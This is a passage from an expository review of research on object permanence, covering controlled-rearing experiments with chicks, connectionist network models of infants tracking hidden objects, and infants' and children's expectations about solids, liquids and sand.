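Infants' own activity may also matter. Three-month-olds who saw one rod behind the box tended to look back and forth between its ends, and did better on an unrelated test of visual search. Infants who more often looked at objects while handling them were more likely to expect a rotating wedge to have a solid back. These are correlations, though, and a more mature infant might do both things better. Johnson also argues that a suitable learner can get this ability from experience, citing a neural network that he and Denis Mareschal trained to perceive the hidden rod.

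Spelke counters that the change could come from growth, or that infants may have had the ability all along and only later become able to show it. She would accept that infants learn this knowledge if different surroundings produced different knowledge. The training experiment nearly meets this standard, because the groups differed only in what they had just watched. But during training the infants saw a ball that was never hidden, so the training could not have taught them directly that a hidden ball keeps moving. They may have learned the ball's path and then extended it behind the box with an ability they already had. Johnson instead interprets the result as infants learning to associate the visible path with the partly hidden one. The experiment does not clearly favour either explanation.

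Johnson also complains that nativists mostly ignore how infants come to perceive objects as adults do. Spelke answers that empiricists take a starting point for granted too. Her reply is fair, but nativists still need to explain how growth could produce an expectation about cups.

### Chicks raised in artificial worlds

Researchers can raise chicks, but not children, in a place where nothing ever passes behind anything else. Chicks can walk on their first day, and they imprint, which means they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore infer where a chick thinks an object is by watching where it goes.

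Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara let chicks imprint on a fully visible triangle. The chicks later preferred a triangle with its middle hidden to a display of only the visible pieces, although they had never seen one thing hide another. Spelke concluded that the ability to complete hidden shapes is innate in chicks. Johnson was less convinced, partly because adult pigeons had failed a similar test.

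In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a display at either end. The chambers contained no solid objects. The food was grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain does not keep its shape as an object does.

In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around a virtual room and never went behind anything. Testing began on the fifth day. When a chick walked up to the object, two screens rose from the virtual floor. On some trials the object moved behind one of them. On harder trials one of the screens slid to the middle, covered the object and slid back, so the chick had to work out that the object had moved with the screen. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes while cameras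 recorded how long the chick spent near each screen.

The second experiment used eight more chicks. Over four days, they saw the object go behind one of two screens thousands of times. When the screens came down, four of the chicks always saw the object behind the same screen, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite one, which it could not have reached by any continuous path. The object's location was equally predictable for both groups. If chicks learn where hidden objects are from what they see, the second group should have gone to the opposite screen when tested. The screens never came down during the test, so the chicks could not learn the answer there.

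| What the chicks saw while growing up | Test | Chicks | Effect size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | Object moves behind a screen | 8 | 2.31 | .0003 |
| Nothing hidden | Screen covers the object and carries it away | 8 | 1.45 | .005 |
| Object reappears behind the same screen | Object moves behind a screen | 4 | 2.29 | .02 |
| Object reappears behind the opposite screen | Object moves behind a screen | 4 | 2.00 | .03 |

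In every case, the chicks preferred the screen where the object would be if it had moved continuously. The preference was strongest early on and weak in the second minute. In the first minute, all 16 chicks showed it reliably, except one on the harder trials.

The chicks completed an average of well over a thousand trials each, so there is little doubt about how they behaved, but it is less clear how well they represent other chicks. With four chicks per group, two groups would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations before an ordinary test at the 5% level could detect the difference. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate difference between the effects of the two kinds of rearing. Still, thousands of contrary examples did not reverse the preference in any of the four chicks that saw them.

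### What the chicks may have known

A chick might go to the place where it last saw the object, without any idea that the object is still there. The harder trials count against this explanation, because the chick last saw the object in the middle and then had to follow the screen. But the second experiment had no such trials, so the explanation could still account for the behavior of the chicks raised in the unnatural world.

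An informal critique, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, accepts the results but suggests a more elaborate mechanism of this sort. Part of the midbrain turns an animal's eyes and head toward things that matter to it. It might keep a map that marks where things worth approaching are, and shift the marks to follow visible motion. This could also lead a chick to the correct screen on the harder trials. If evolution fixed the mechanism and it doesn't learn, no number of contrary examples would change it. The proposal is speculative, as the critique acknowledges. If it is right, chicks have an innate way of finding hidden things, but not necessarily a principle of continuity that they could apply to anything else.

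Experience does affect chicks in other conditions. Wood and colleagues, citing *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence* (Prasad, Wood and Wood, 2019), report that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place develop impaired object permanence. In both of the 2024 experiments, the object moved smoothly whenever the chicks could see it. Chicks may therefore need to see smooth motion before they assume, without further learning, that it continues out of sight. That would still be a strong innate bias, since the chicks in the unnatural world kept to it even though what they saw there contradicted it, but it would be less than a complete innate understanding of hidden objects.

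Evidence from other studies of chicks is also mixed. *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, reports that chicks as young as two days pass some tests with completely hidden objects but fail others. They are worse, for example, at using a ball's direction of travel to predict where it will end up. Chicks' ability to recognise objects seems to depend on what they have seen. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

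The first of the 2024 experiments produced results consistent with earlier work on newly hatched chicks. The second produced more surprising results, which have no known replication.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to people. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* argues that birds and mammals process what they see with similar brain circuits, though the circuits are arranged differently. But a chick has to follow its mother almost as soon as it hatches, while a human infant is carried for months and has time to learn. Wood and colleagues leave open whether animals that mature slowly and learn more flexibly have the same ability.

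### Activity in the eye before birth

Chicks that learned nothing about hidden objects after hatching might still have learned something relevant inside the egg. In chicks, ferrets and other animals, cells in the retina fire spontaneously in waves before the eyes open. Each wave is a patch of activity that holds together and travels along a continuous path, so the signals it sends to the rest of the brain somewhat resemble those produced by a moving object.

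The developing brain could learn from these waves through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a connection when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one. If three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row and waves often sweep from A to C, then A fires just before B, and B just before C, so the connections from A to B and from B to C grow stronger. Later, activity in A alone will tend to excite B and then C, so the circuit is biased towards continuous motion even though the animal has never seen anything move.

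Wood and colleagues suggest that this is how chicks acquire their bias, and that a critical period, after which the circuit stops changing, might protect the bias from later evidence. They cite simulations in which waves and this learning rule together prepared networks for visual tasks. Some direct evidence that waves matter comes from *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that disrupting the waves' direction in young mice altered how midbrain cells later responded to movement.

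This is a problem for the premise that whatever is not learned from experience is innate. The premise holds if "experience" means seeing objects, because the chick has had retinal waves but has seen nothing. Spelke uses "innate" in this sense. But if "experience" includes any structured activity that changes the brain through a learning rule, the chick learned the bias before hatching. Johnson calls such prenatal processes "tantamount to a kind of 'visual experience'", though he thinks infants learn about edges from them and about hiding only after birth.

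The waves also don't fully explain the chicks' behavior. They could teach a brain that patches of activity hold together and move continuously, but no wave passes behind something and comes out on the other side. A brain trained on them would still have to infer that things it can no longer see also move continuously. Researchers could test the idea by altering the waves before hatching and checking whether the chicks still search behind the correct screen.

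### Which senses of "innate" survive

The evidence supports some senses of "innate" better than others, and supports all of them better for chicks than for people.

| Sense of "innate" | Hidden objects, in chicks | Hidden objects, in human infants |
|---|---|---|
| Present at birth | Probable, since chicks pass some tests at two days | Not shown |
| Not learned from seeing objects hidden | Good evidence | Undecided |
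| Unchangeable by contrary experience | True of jumps out of sight, in a very small sample | Untested |
| Typical of the species | Probable | Probable, but learning would have the same result |

Infants have had plenty of chances to learn object permanence by four months, so their early competence does not prove that it is innate in humans. The chick experiments make an innate bias more plausible, because they show that at least one species can have the expectation without ever having seen an object hidden. But the best-supported bias is fairly modest. It is the expectation that things keep moving continuously when they pass out of sight. There is much less evidence that animals or infants begin with expectations about cohesion, solidity and contact, since the chicks only had to choose between two hiding places.

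## How small networks learn to keep track of hidden objects

Infants have time to learn object permanence by four months, but seeing things come and go might not give them enough information to learn it. Researchers can test this with connectionist models. They build a network with no expectations about hidden objects, train it on simple events and check whether such expectations develop.

In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata, McClelland and colleagues built a small network to accompany their experiments, in which infants pulled or pressed something to get a toy.

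### A network that predicts when a ball will reappear

The network's world is a row of seven places, each with a front and a back. A barrier two places wide can move along the front, and a ball can sit at one place at the back. Each of the 14 input units stands for the front or back of one place and is on when something visible is there. When the barrier covers the ball, the ball's unit turns off, so the input is the same as if there had never been a ball.

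In a typical event, the barrier starts at the left, moves one place at a time until it covers the ball, waits and then moves back. The ball stays hidden for three to seven steps. At every step the network predicts its next input, and backpropagation uses the error to adjust the weights. The next input is hard to predict just before the barrier uncovers the ball's place. Only half of the events with a barrier have a ball, so a network that used only its current input could do no better than predict a ball at half strength every time.

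This network can do better because it has recurrent connections, which feed its earlier activity back in. Between the input and the prediction are 15 hidden units, so called because they are neither input nor output. A further set of context units stores a running average of their activity:

new context = 0.5 × old context + 0.5 × hidden-unit activity

At the next step, the hidden units receive both the new input and the context, so a ball can keep affecting them after its input unit turns off. At first this doesn't help, because the weights are small random numbers. But whenever the network fails to predict a ball's reappearance, backpropagation adjusts the weights so that any remaining trace of the ball contributes more to predicting its return.

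Munakata and colleagues measured how strongly the network predicted a ball just before a hidden ball was due to reappear, and subtracted its prediction at the same point in sequences with no ball. This difference grew gradually over 1,000 rounds of training, and was larger when the ball had been hidden for less time. Twenty networks with different starting weights all showed this pattern.

They also compared the hidden units' activity in events with and without a ball, to isolate the activity that represented the ball. After 100 rounds of training, this activity was weak once the barrier covered the ball. After 1,000 rounds, it was much more like the activity for a visible ball. The network had learned to maintain its representation of the ball when the ball was no longer in the input.

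### One memory for looking and reaching

Shinskey and Munakata's explanation depends on this kind of memory, in which a weak representation is enough for looking but not for reaching. In *Connectionist models of development*, Munakata and McClelland (2003) call such a representation graded because its strength can vary, for example with how many units are active and how strongly.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the memory of a hidden cup starts at 1 and keeps a fraction *w* of its strength at each step, so that after *n* steps its strength is *w*<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose also that an infant needs a strength of 0.1 to look longer at an impossible event and 0.5 to reach for the cup. Experience gradually raises *w*:

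| Steps hidden | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125: looking only | 0.343: looking only | 0.729: looking and reaching |
| 5 | 0.031: neither | 0.168: looking only | 0.590: looking and reaching |
| 7 | 0.008: neither | 0.082: neither | 0.478: looking only |

After three steps, the infant with *w* = 0.5 would look longer but not reach, while the one with *w* = 0.9 would do both. The older infant has the same kind of memory, but it fades more slowly. The example also shows why a longer wait can make a task harder. The psychologist Adele Diamond found a similar effect with the A-not-B error, which infants under 7.5 months made after delays of less than two seconds but 12-month-olds could avoid after delays of over ten.

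The model has no fixed thresholds. Munakata and colleagues gave the network a second output, which made the same predictions from the same hidden units but started training later and learned at a tenth of the rate. This second output stood in for reaching. Partway through training, the first output was sensitive to hidden balls, while the second responded to visible balls but hardly at all to hidden ones. Much like the network, seven-month-olds show sensitivity to hidden objects but seldom reach for them.

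The researchers then froze the second output's weights so that only the memory could improve. That output eventually did about as well as in a normal network. When they froze the memory instead, the output improved less, especially after long delays. A better memory can therefore be enough to produce searching, without any improvement in planning or reaching.

However, the model does not explain why reaching should need a stronger memory, because the researchers made the second output slow. They suggest that reaching takes more effort or that infants get less practice at it. They also propose a reason why infants search in the dark before they search under covers. A cover gives visual evidence that no toy is there, which a weak memory might not overcome, whereas darkness gives no such evidence.

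### Separate routes for what and where

Mareschal, Plunkett and Harris (1995), in *Developing Object Permanence*, agree that representations get stronger with experience, but add a different reason for late reaching. To follow a hidden toy with its eyes, an infant needs to know only where the toy is. To decide whether to reach for it, the infant must also know what it is, because not every object is worth reaching for. Infants may reach late because they have to learn to combine the two kinds of information.

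The model's input is a grid of 4 × 25 cells, each with four feature detectors. Four kinds of object move across the grid, often passing behind a screen. One route learns what each object is. Its five units learn to respond to the same object wherever it appears, using a rule that relies on objects usually staying in view from one moment to the next.

The other route ignores features and learns where the object is going. Each of its 100 memory units feeds 0.3 of its activity back to itself, so a moving object leaves a fading trail. A layer of 75 hidden units uses the trail to predict the object's next position. A third part of the network combines the two routes to produce a retrieval response. The correct response is the next position for the two objects that the researchers labelled desirable, and no response for the other two. The researchers published a later version with the same two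 routes in 1999.

After 30,000 presentations, the network could predict each position of an object behind the screen and when it would come out, even when two successive inputs were identical. When a desirable object stayed in view, the network quickly learned both to track and to retrieve it. When the object was hidden, tracking started to become more accurate than retrieval after about 5,000 presentations and was still more accurate at around 20,000, but retrieval later reached the same level.

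Mareschal and colleagues checked their explanation with the undesirable objects. The network can respond correctly to these without using their position, so it has nothing to combine, and it learned to ignore them faster than it learned to track them. This fits the explanation, but producing no response is also easier than producing a correct position, and the test does not separate these two reasons.

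Munakata and colleagues object that infants' looking depends on what an object is as well as where it is. Mareschal and colleagues had already suggested that the "what" route alone could produce surprise, because its units stay active for a while after an object disappears. That could explain surprise at a toy that changes colour behind a screen. But in the experiment with the tall and short rabbits, infants of 5.5 months seemed to combine the rabbit's height with the moment it passed the window. If so, they could combine the two kinds of information long before they searched under covers. The model may therefore be better at explaining why infants track hidden objects before they reach for them than why they show surprise before they reach.

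The network tracked fast objects more reliably than slow ones, because fast objects left more distinctive trails. The researchers tested this new prediction with 36 infants aged two to six months and found that they also tracked a moving bull's-eye more when it moved faster. This is better evidence for the model than a match with results the researchers already knew, though fast objects might simply hold infants' attention better.

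Another experiment could help separate the two accounts. Infants would first learn that every object in the game is worth having, so they would not need to identify a hidden one before reaching for it. Their delay in searching should then shrink if it comes from having to combine what the object is with where it is, but not if it comes from a weak memory of its position.

### Learning that a partly hidden rod is one object

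Mareschal also worked with Scott Johnson on the partly hidden rod, which newborns seem to see as two things and four-month-olds as one. Mareschal and Johnson (2002), in *Learning to perceive object unity*, gave their networks seven yes-or-no cues:

- whether anything is moving
- whether there is movement both above and below the box
- whether the two movements match
- whether the visible edges are parallel
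- whether the edges would meet if they continued behind the box
- whether parts of the background texture appear or disappear
- whether the edges run right up to the box

The networks had to learn how these cues relate to the number of objects. When the rod was to one side of the box, they received the answer directly. When the rod moved behind the box, they had only a fading memory of it. The target for learning at time *t* was

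*T*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) + 0.4 × *T*(*t* − 1)

where *E* is the direct answer, which is 0 while the rod is partly hidden. If the target was 1 just before the rod went behind the box, it was 0.4 at the next step, then 0.16, then 0.064. During those few steps, the networks could associate the cues from a partly hidden rod with the remembered answer. In the tests they received only the partly hidden part of the event, so they had to use the cues.

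Mareschal and Johnson trained ten networks on four simple events and ten on a richer set of eight, then tested both groups on 26. They concluded that richer training improved generalisation, but the percentages they give come from different sets of events. The events that each group got wrong allow a fairer comparison:

| | Simple training | Richer training |
|---|---|---|
| Events used in training | 4 | 8 |
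| Correct on events not used to train that group | 15 of 22 (68%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Correct on events not used to train either group | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

The richer training set included three of the events that the simply trained networks got wrong, in which two objects moved in opposite directions. On the 16 events that were new to both groups of networks, the groups did not differ in the number they got correct. Richer training clearly helped with the events it included, but there is little evidence that it helped with others.

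The mistakes changed with the richer training set, in which edges that were both parallel and able to meet always belonged to one object. The networks also treated either cue alone as a sign of one object, which caused all four of their errors on new events.

At first, the networks with richer training nearly always output "two objects", as newborns seem to, and only later learned to output "one". Six of their eight training events contained two objects, so "two" was a good default. The similarity to newborns may therefore come from the choice of training events. For the networks to explain newborns' behavior, newborns would have to learn the same bias within days of birth.

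In one network that Mareschal and Johnson examined closely, the cues had almost no influence for the first 1,000 training steps, but by 2,000 several of them mattered. Munakata and McClelland describe similar jumps in a network that learned about balance scales. Its early layers could not improve much until later layers used their activity, and the later layers needed that activity to be informative before they could improve much, so learning was slow at first and then sped up. A child's ability could also appear suddenly even if the learning behind it was gradual.

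### What the designers built in

None of these networks started from nothing:

| Model | What the designers built in | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Munakata and colleagues | Separate input units for the ball and the barrier; recurrent memory; the task of predicting the next input; a slower output for reaching | To keep the ball's representation active while the ball is hidden |
| Mareschal and colleagues | Feature detectors; separate "what" and "where" routes; memory units with a fixed rate of fading; which objects are desirable | To recognise four objects, predict where they will go and combine the two |
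| Mareschal and Johnson | Detectors for seven cues; direct perception of whether a fully visible rod is one object; a short memory of the answer | Which combinations of cues indicate one object |

In Elman's terms, the recurrent connections and separate routes are innate architecture, and the late start of the reaching output is innate timing. The cue detectors are closer to innate representations, because the designers fixed them and training never changed them. Mareschal and Johnson think a short period of visual experience might produce such detectors in babies, so they do not claim that babies are born with them. They describe their account as neither purely nativist nor purely empiricist.

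The models also had much less to learn than an infant does. Munakata and colleagues acknowledge that they divided the input into objects for their network, and they don't assume that infants receive input already divided this way. Their model therefore can't show how an infant learns that a cup is a bounded thing separate from the table.

### Marcus's objection and the connectionist replies

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that such networks learn something much narrower than object permanence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

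1. Anyone who understands object permanence expects an object to persist wherever it is and however it becomes hidden.
2. These networks predict its return only in events very similar to those in training.
3. They therefore have not learned object permanence, and infants who do generalise must have something more, such as an innate principle.

Marcus's simulations suggested that networks like the one built by Munakata and colleagues would fail if the barrier came from the other side or the ball was in a different place. This is because the learning rule doesn't change a weight while its input is zero. In training, the ball was always in the same place, so the weights from the units for other places at the back never changed. The correct output of the prediction units for those places was also always 0. If a ball then appeared in one of those places and the barrier covered it, the network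 would not have learned to predict its return.

His other objection is that these networks do not represent individual objects. An input unit for a ball comes on for any ball in that place, so if someone replaced the ball with an identical one behind the barrier, nothing in the network would change, though an adult would say it was now a different ball. The network of Mareschal and colleagues would also have trouble with two hidden objects. Its "what" route might register a cup and a duck, and its "where" route two positions, but nothing would record which object was in which position. This problem never arose because the network had only one object at a time.

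Munakata and colleagues accept that their network would fail most of Marcus's tests, but they blame its narrow training. Animals that have seen only horizontal lines seem blind to vertical ones, whereas infants see things hidden in many places and from many directions. They also showed some generalisation in another simulation with 35 objects, each represented by a different combination of three active units out of seven. Networks trained on 30 of these objects did almost as well with the other five, because the new objects shared features with the old ones and so used connections that training had already changed.

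They also expect that successful models will need more structure, such as units that represent positions relative to an object. The network would then represent a cup hidden on the left more like one hidden on the right, and what it learned about one would carry over to the other. This is a good answer to the problem of place, but it gives Marcus part of what he wanted, because the designers would be adding an inductive bias. That bias would be weaker than an innate principle of permanence, since the network would still have to learn that hidden things come back.

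Finally, Munakata and colleagues question whether infants follow a principle at all. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without reasoning from them, and infants might likewise behave as if they had a principle of permanence. That is reasonable, but we still need to explain how widely infants generalise. The researchers treat this as an empirical question, to be settled by training networks on experience like that of infants. The objection about individuals is harder to answer this way, because more varied training with one ball at a time would not teach a network to track two balls as separate objects.

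### Whether infants learn this way

The models show that a network can learn a limited form of object permanence from events like these. No ball vanished permanently during the training of Munakata and colleagues' network, but the network learned from its own failed predictions, as Bates argued infants could.

The network also learned fairly quickly. Each round of training included five events in which the barrier hid the ball. The network was slightly sensitive to hidden balls after 500 such events and had seen 5,000 by the end of training. A four-month-old was estimated to have seen roughly 33,000. An infant's world is far more complicated than a row of seven places, so the comparison can't show that 33,000 would be enough, but it gives no reason to think that infants see too few of these events to learn.

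Infants may not learn this way. Two models reproduced the delay between looking or tracking and reaching but explained it differently, so a match with infants' behaviour cannot establish that either explanation is right. Mareschal and Johnson call their own work an "existence proof" of one way that infants could learn, and say that humans may use another.

The results with chicks make it hard to extend this account to all animals. Some chicks were raised in a chamber where nothing was ever hidden. The network of Munakata and colleagues could not have learned there what these chicks expected, because no object would have reappeared to correct its predictions. Other chicks were raised in chambers where objects reappeared unnaturally. There, the network would have learned from its errors to predict that the object was behind the opposite screen, but the chicks did not come to expect this.

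Evidence from human infants is less clear. These networks learn from repeated disappearances and reappearances, but such events did not help the four-month-olds in the training experiment by Johnson, Amso and Slemmer. One short session may have been too little for the infants, since the network of Munakata and colleagues needed hundreds of these events to show even a slight effect.

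## How infants and children tell objects from substances

The networks that learned to track a hidden ball were given nothing that could spill, and most infants in the experiments on hidden objects saw only solid things such as boxes, balls and toy rabbits. But outside the laboratory, infants spend much of their day with milk, bathwater and mashed food.

A cup differs from water in two ways that are easy to confuse. Physically, water runs through a sieve and a spoon sinks into it, while a cup stays on the sieve and stops the spoon. We also categorize them differently, counting cups as individuals but identifying water by its material.

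The two distinctions usually coincide, because most things we count are solid. Rips and Hespos mention exceptions on both sides:

| | Counted as individuals | Identified by material |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | Cup, chair | Silver, wood |
| Not solid | Jellyfish, soufflé | Water, milk |

An infant could therefore know exactly how water moves without thinking of it as a kind of stuff. Grammar is only a rough guide to either distinction, since an English speaker can call the same animals "cows" or "cattle".

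### What five-month-olds expect of water and sand

In *Five-Month-Old Infants Have Different Expectations for Solids and Liquids*, Hespos, Ferry and Rips (2009) used blue water and a piece of blue resin to test whether infants distinguish liquids from solids. The solid resin looked just like the water when the glass stood still. Half of the 32 infants watched an experimenter tilt and roll a glass of water, whose surface stayed level. The other half watched the same movements with the resin, whose surface tilted with the glass.

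After habituation, all the infants saw two events in turn. In one, water poured from one glass into another, and in the other, the resin tumbled across in a single lump. Infants looked longer at the event that did not match what they had seen earlier (an average of 37.1 seconds) than at the one that did (28.4 seconds), and 26 of the 32 infants showed this pattern. Each event was the mismatch for half of the infants, so the result can't have come from one event being more interesting than the other.

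But pouring water looks a little like sloshing water, so the infants who had seen water might only have recognised a similar movement. The experimenters therefore tested 30 more infants with an event in which the contents of the glass stayed still. A hand lowered a pipe into the glass, and the pipe either sank to the bottom or stopped at the surface. Infants who had seen the water looked longer when the pipe stopped, and those who had seen the resin looked longer when it sank. On average, infants looked at the mismatched event for 29.1 seconds and the matching one for 23.3 seconds, and 26 of the 30 looked longer at the mismatch. These infants had connected how a surface moves when the glass tilts with whether it lets a pipe through, although the two properties look nothing alike.

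Both outcomes were possible, since a person can hold a pipe at the surface of water. The infants may have known only that this rarely happens.

Hespos and four colleagues continued this work in *Five-Month-Old Infants Have General Knowledge of How Nonsolid Substances Behave and Interact* (2016). They first used water and a matching solid again, but put a grid inside the second glass. Infants expected the water to run through the grid and the solid to stay on top. The experimenters then replaced the water with less familiar materials. Infants who had seen sand shift in a tilted cup expected it to pass through a grid. Other infants, who had seen tiny glass balls shift in the same way, expected a solid object to sink into them.

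In all of these tests, the nonsolid did the opposite of what a solid would do, so an infant could have passed by knowing only about objects and assuming that anything else behaves the other way. Anderson, Hespos and Rips, in *Five-month-old infants have expectations for the accumulation of nonsolid substances* (2018), looked for a case in which this shortcut would not work. If you drop two apples, you still have two wherever they land. But sand poured twice forms one pile or two, depending on where you pour it, and an infant could not predict this by simply reversing the rule for apples.

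In the first experiment, 34 infants watched black sand fall behind a screen, either from one cup or from two smaller cups held about 15 centimetres apart. The experimenters then removed the screen to reveal one pile or two. To produce the wrong number of piles, they hid a metal divider or a funnel behind the screen. In a second experiment, with 32 infants, the number of cups differed from the number of pours. Either one cup poured half its sand in each of two places, or two cups poured together in one stream.

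| What the infants saw | Looking at one pile (seconds) | Looking at two piles (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One cup, one pour | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Two cups, two pours | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| One cup, two pours | 28.0 | 28.6 |
| Two cups, one merged pour | 20.7 | 24.9 |

In the first experiment, infants looked longer at the wrong number of piles. In the second, they had no reliable expectation. Anderson and colleagues conclude that infants of this age need both cues to agree. They add that infants who treated sand as an object should have expected two piles in both conditions of the second experiment.

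This is weaker evidence than the results with water. In the first experiment, an infant could have matched piles to cups without knowing anything about how sand collects. The second experiment was meant to rule this out, but it found no clear effect of either cups or pours, and with 16 infants in each condition it could easily have missed one. The first experiment does show that five-month-olds can expect a particular number of piles behind a screen, which is surprising because older infants had failed at a similar task.

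### Why infants lose count of sand

Karen Wynn reported in 1992 that infants of about five months can track a simple addition. The infants saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage, then a screen came up to hide it and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two.

Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) compared how eight-month-olds keep track of solid objects and piles of sand. Some infants handled a solid object made to look like a pile of sand, then watched the experimenters lower two such objects onto a stage on threads. Others handled real sand and watched the experimenters pour two piles. The objects and the piles looked the same on the stage. Infants looked longer when one of the two objects was missing, but not when one of the two piles was. Carey's *Do constraints on word meanings reflect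 prelinguistic cognitive architecture?* gives an early account of the experiments.

The infants might have thought that the second lot of sand had landed on the first and made one bigger pile. The experimenters therefore used two separate screens, with a pile behind each. Eight-month-olds still failed, and according to Carey, 12-month-olds did too. This version is close to a test of object permanence for sand, because the infant only has to expect that the sand behind the second screen is still there.

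In 2007 Spelke and Kinzler concluded that infants have principled expectations about objects but not about substances. The experiments with water and sand make that hard to accept in general, because five-month-olds have several correct expectations about both. There must be a narrower reason why they lose count.

Carey thinks that infants may represent what they see as "some sand", for which the number of portions doesn't matter. If so, their failure is a sign that they already distinguish countable things from uncountable stuff. Alternatively, she suggests, the infants may have found the sand harder to follow, because poured sand changes from a cupful to a stream to a pile, while the solid object looks the same throughout.

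Experiments with solid things that break or are taken apart support a version of Carey's first explanation. Eight-month-olds in a study by Chiang and Wynn kept track of two pyramids of Lego bricks, but not if they saw the experimenter take the pyramids apart and push the bricks into piles. In another study, infants crawled to a container with two crackers rather than one with a single cracker, unless the two had come from breaking a large cracker in half. Bricks and crackers are as solid as dolls, so being nonsolid can't be the only reason infants lose track of things, and losing cohesion seems to be enough.

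Poor memory for sand is a less likely explanation. Gao, Levine and Huttenlocher showed nine-month-olds a clear container a quarter full of red liquid, then hid the container and poured in more. The infants looked longer when the container was still a quarter full afterwards than when it was three-quarters full, so they must have remembered roughly how much liquid they had seen.

Two equal piles contain twice as much sand as one, so infants might have noticed that half the sand was missing even without counting the piles. Hespos, Dora and colleagues (2011), in *Infants make quantity discriminations for substances*, suggest a reason they didn't, though the study did not set out to answer this question. The researchers repeatedly poured either 30 or 120 grams of blue sand onto a plate in full view. After habituation, infants of three, seven and ten months looked longer when the amount changed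 by this factor of four. When one amount was only twice the other, girls aged seven to 13 months noticed the change but boys did not. The test with two piles also involved a twofold difference, while the difference with the red liquid was threefold. A twofold difference in sand is probably too small for many infants to notice.

Anderson's five-month-olds could not have relied on the total amount, because one large cup held 130 grams and the two small ones held 65 grams each. Their success suggests that infants can sometimes distinguish one pile from two. But their task was easier than the eight-month-olds' task, because they saw the pouring many times and both streams fell at once. The eight-month-olds had to remember a hidden pile while the experimenters poured another.

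It seems likely that infants can represent sand but don't readily treat each portion as an individual to remember and add to others. Rips and Hespos think this is because nothing seems to have given a poured pile its form. They predict that infants would do better if the experimenter moulded the sand into piles that hold together. This test would be worth trying, but moulded sand is also more cohesive, so success would also fit the explanation based on cohesion.

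### Quine's claim about language

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that children learn to pick out individual objects by learning grammar. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, describes this as the claim that young children lack the logical resources for certain concepts, such as "cup", which determine what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing again. She attributes a similar claim to Piaget. Quine's argument can be reconstructed like this:

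1. To have a concept of objects, a child must be able to tell one cup from two, and the same cup from another just like it.
2. A child who says "cup" on seeing a cup need not do either. The child could mean only that there is some cup around, as "water" can mean that there is some water around.
3. Grammar is what first requires children to make these distinctions, because they have to learn when to say "a cup", "many cups" or "another cup", but "more milk".
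4. Children therefore acquire the concept of an object by learning this grammar.

The second premise is a good reason not to read too much into a child's first words. But infants who can't speak already seem to make the distinctions in the first premise. Wynn's infants expected two dolls rather than one, and the four-month-olds who watched objects come out from behind two separated screens inferred that there must be two. If these infants distinguished one object from another identical one, that ability can't come from grammar.

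Someone sympathetic to Quine could answer that these infants were tracking positions and paths, and had no concept of a cup. This is reasonable, since Xu and Carey found that ten-month-olds don't use the difference between a cup and a toy to infer that there are two objects. Carey reports that the few who did infer two objects tended to understand the words for them. Learning words may help infants acquire concepts such as "cup", but infants who already had the concepts might also find the words easier to learn. Either way, these infants were learning nouns and were still far from mastering the plurals and quantifiers in Quine's account.

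### New words for solids and nonsolids

Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested children who were just beginning to learn the relevant grammar. In Rips and Hespos's description of the method, the experimenter shows a two-year-old an unfamiliar object, such as a brass T-shaped plumbing joint, and says, "This is my blicket." The experimenter then presents a plastic joint of the same shape and three irregular pieces of brass, and asks the child to point to the blicket. In other trials, the child first sees something nonsolid, such as a blob of sawdust, and then chooses between a similar blob of another material and three differently shaped portions of sawdust.

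"My blicket" could refer to an object or a substance, like "my cup" or "my milk", whereas "a blicket" would suggest an object and "some blicket" a substance. Without help from grammar, the children tended to choose the same shape after seeing a solid and the same material after seeing a nonsolid. Psychologists call these tendencies the shape bias and the material bias. Barner and Snedeker (2006) note that children in these studies made the distinction even before they had learned the grammar of count nouns, like "cup", and mass nouns, like "milk".

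This is a problem for Quine, because children who had not yet learned the distinction from grammar should have extended both kinds of name in the same way. The evidence from infants is a stronger objection, because two-year-olds have heard a great deal of language and may have picked up something from it that they don't yet use when they speak.

The children may also have responded without thinking about objects and substances. Nonsolids easily lose their shape, so a child might ignore the shape of a blob and go by its colour and texture. People also respond in much the same way when the experimenter asks "Which is the same?" without using a new name, so the result may reflect what they notice as much as what they think a noun can mean. Children might also learn the two biases from the nouns they already know, and researchers have modelled this possibility with neural networks.

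Shape itself may matter less than the function it suggests. Li, Dunham and Carey (2009) gave adults a similar task with items whose shapes had little to do with any use, and the adults chose between shape and material almost at random, whether or not the items were solid. People may treat a plumbing joint as an object partly because it looks as if someone made it for a purpose.

### English and Japanese

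Quine's claim also implies that children who learn different grammars should divide the world differently. Languages vary greatly in which things they treat as countable. Carey cites John Lucy's argument that in some languages only people are treated as individuals, in others animals are too, and in others, like English, so are most artefacts. Japanese is a useful comparison with English because its nouns don't have to show whether they are count or mass.

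Imai and Gentner (1997) taught new words to children learning English or Japanese. The two groups differed most clearly on solids with simple shapes, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax. English-speaking two-year-olds tended to apply the word to other objects of the same shape, while Japanese-speaking two-year-olds were as likely to apply it to something else of the same material. When the solid had a complex shape, both groups applied the word to objects of the same shape.

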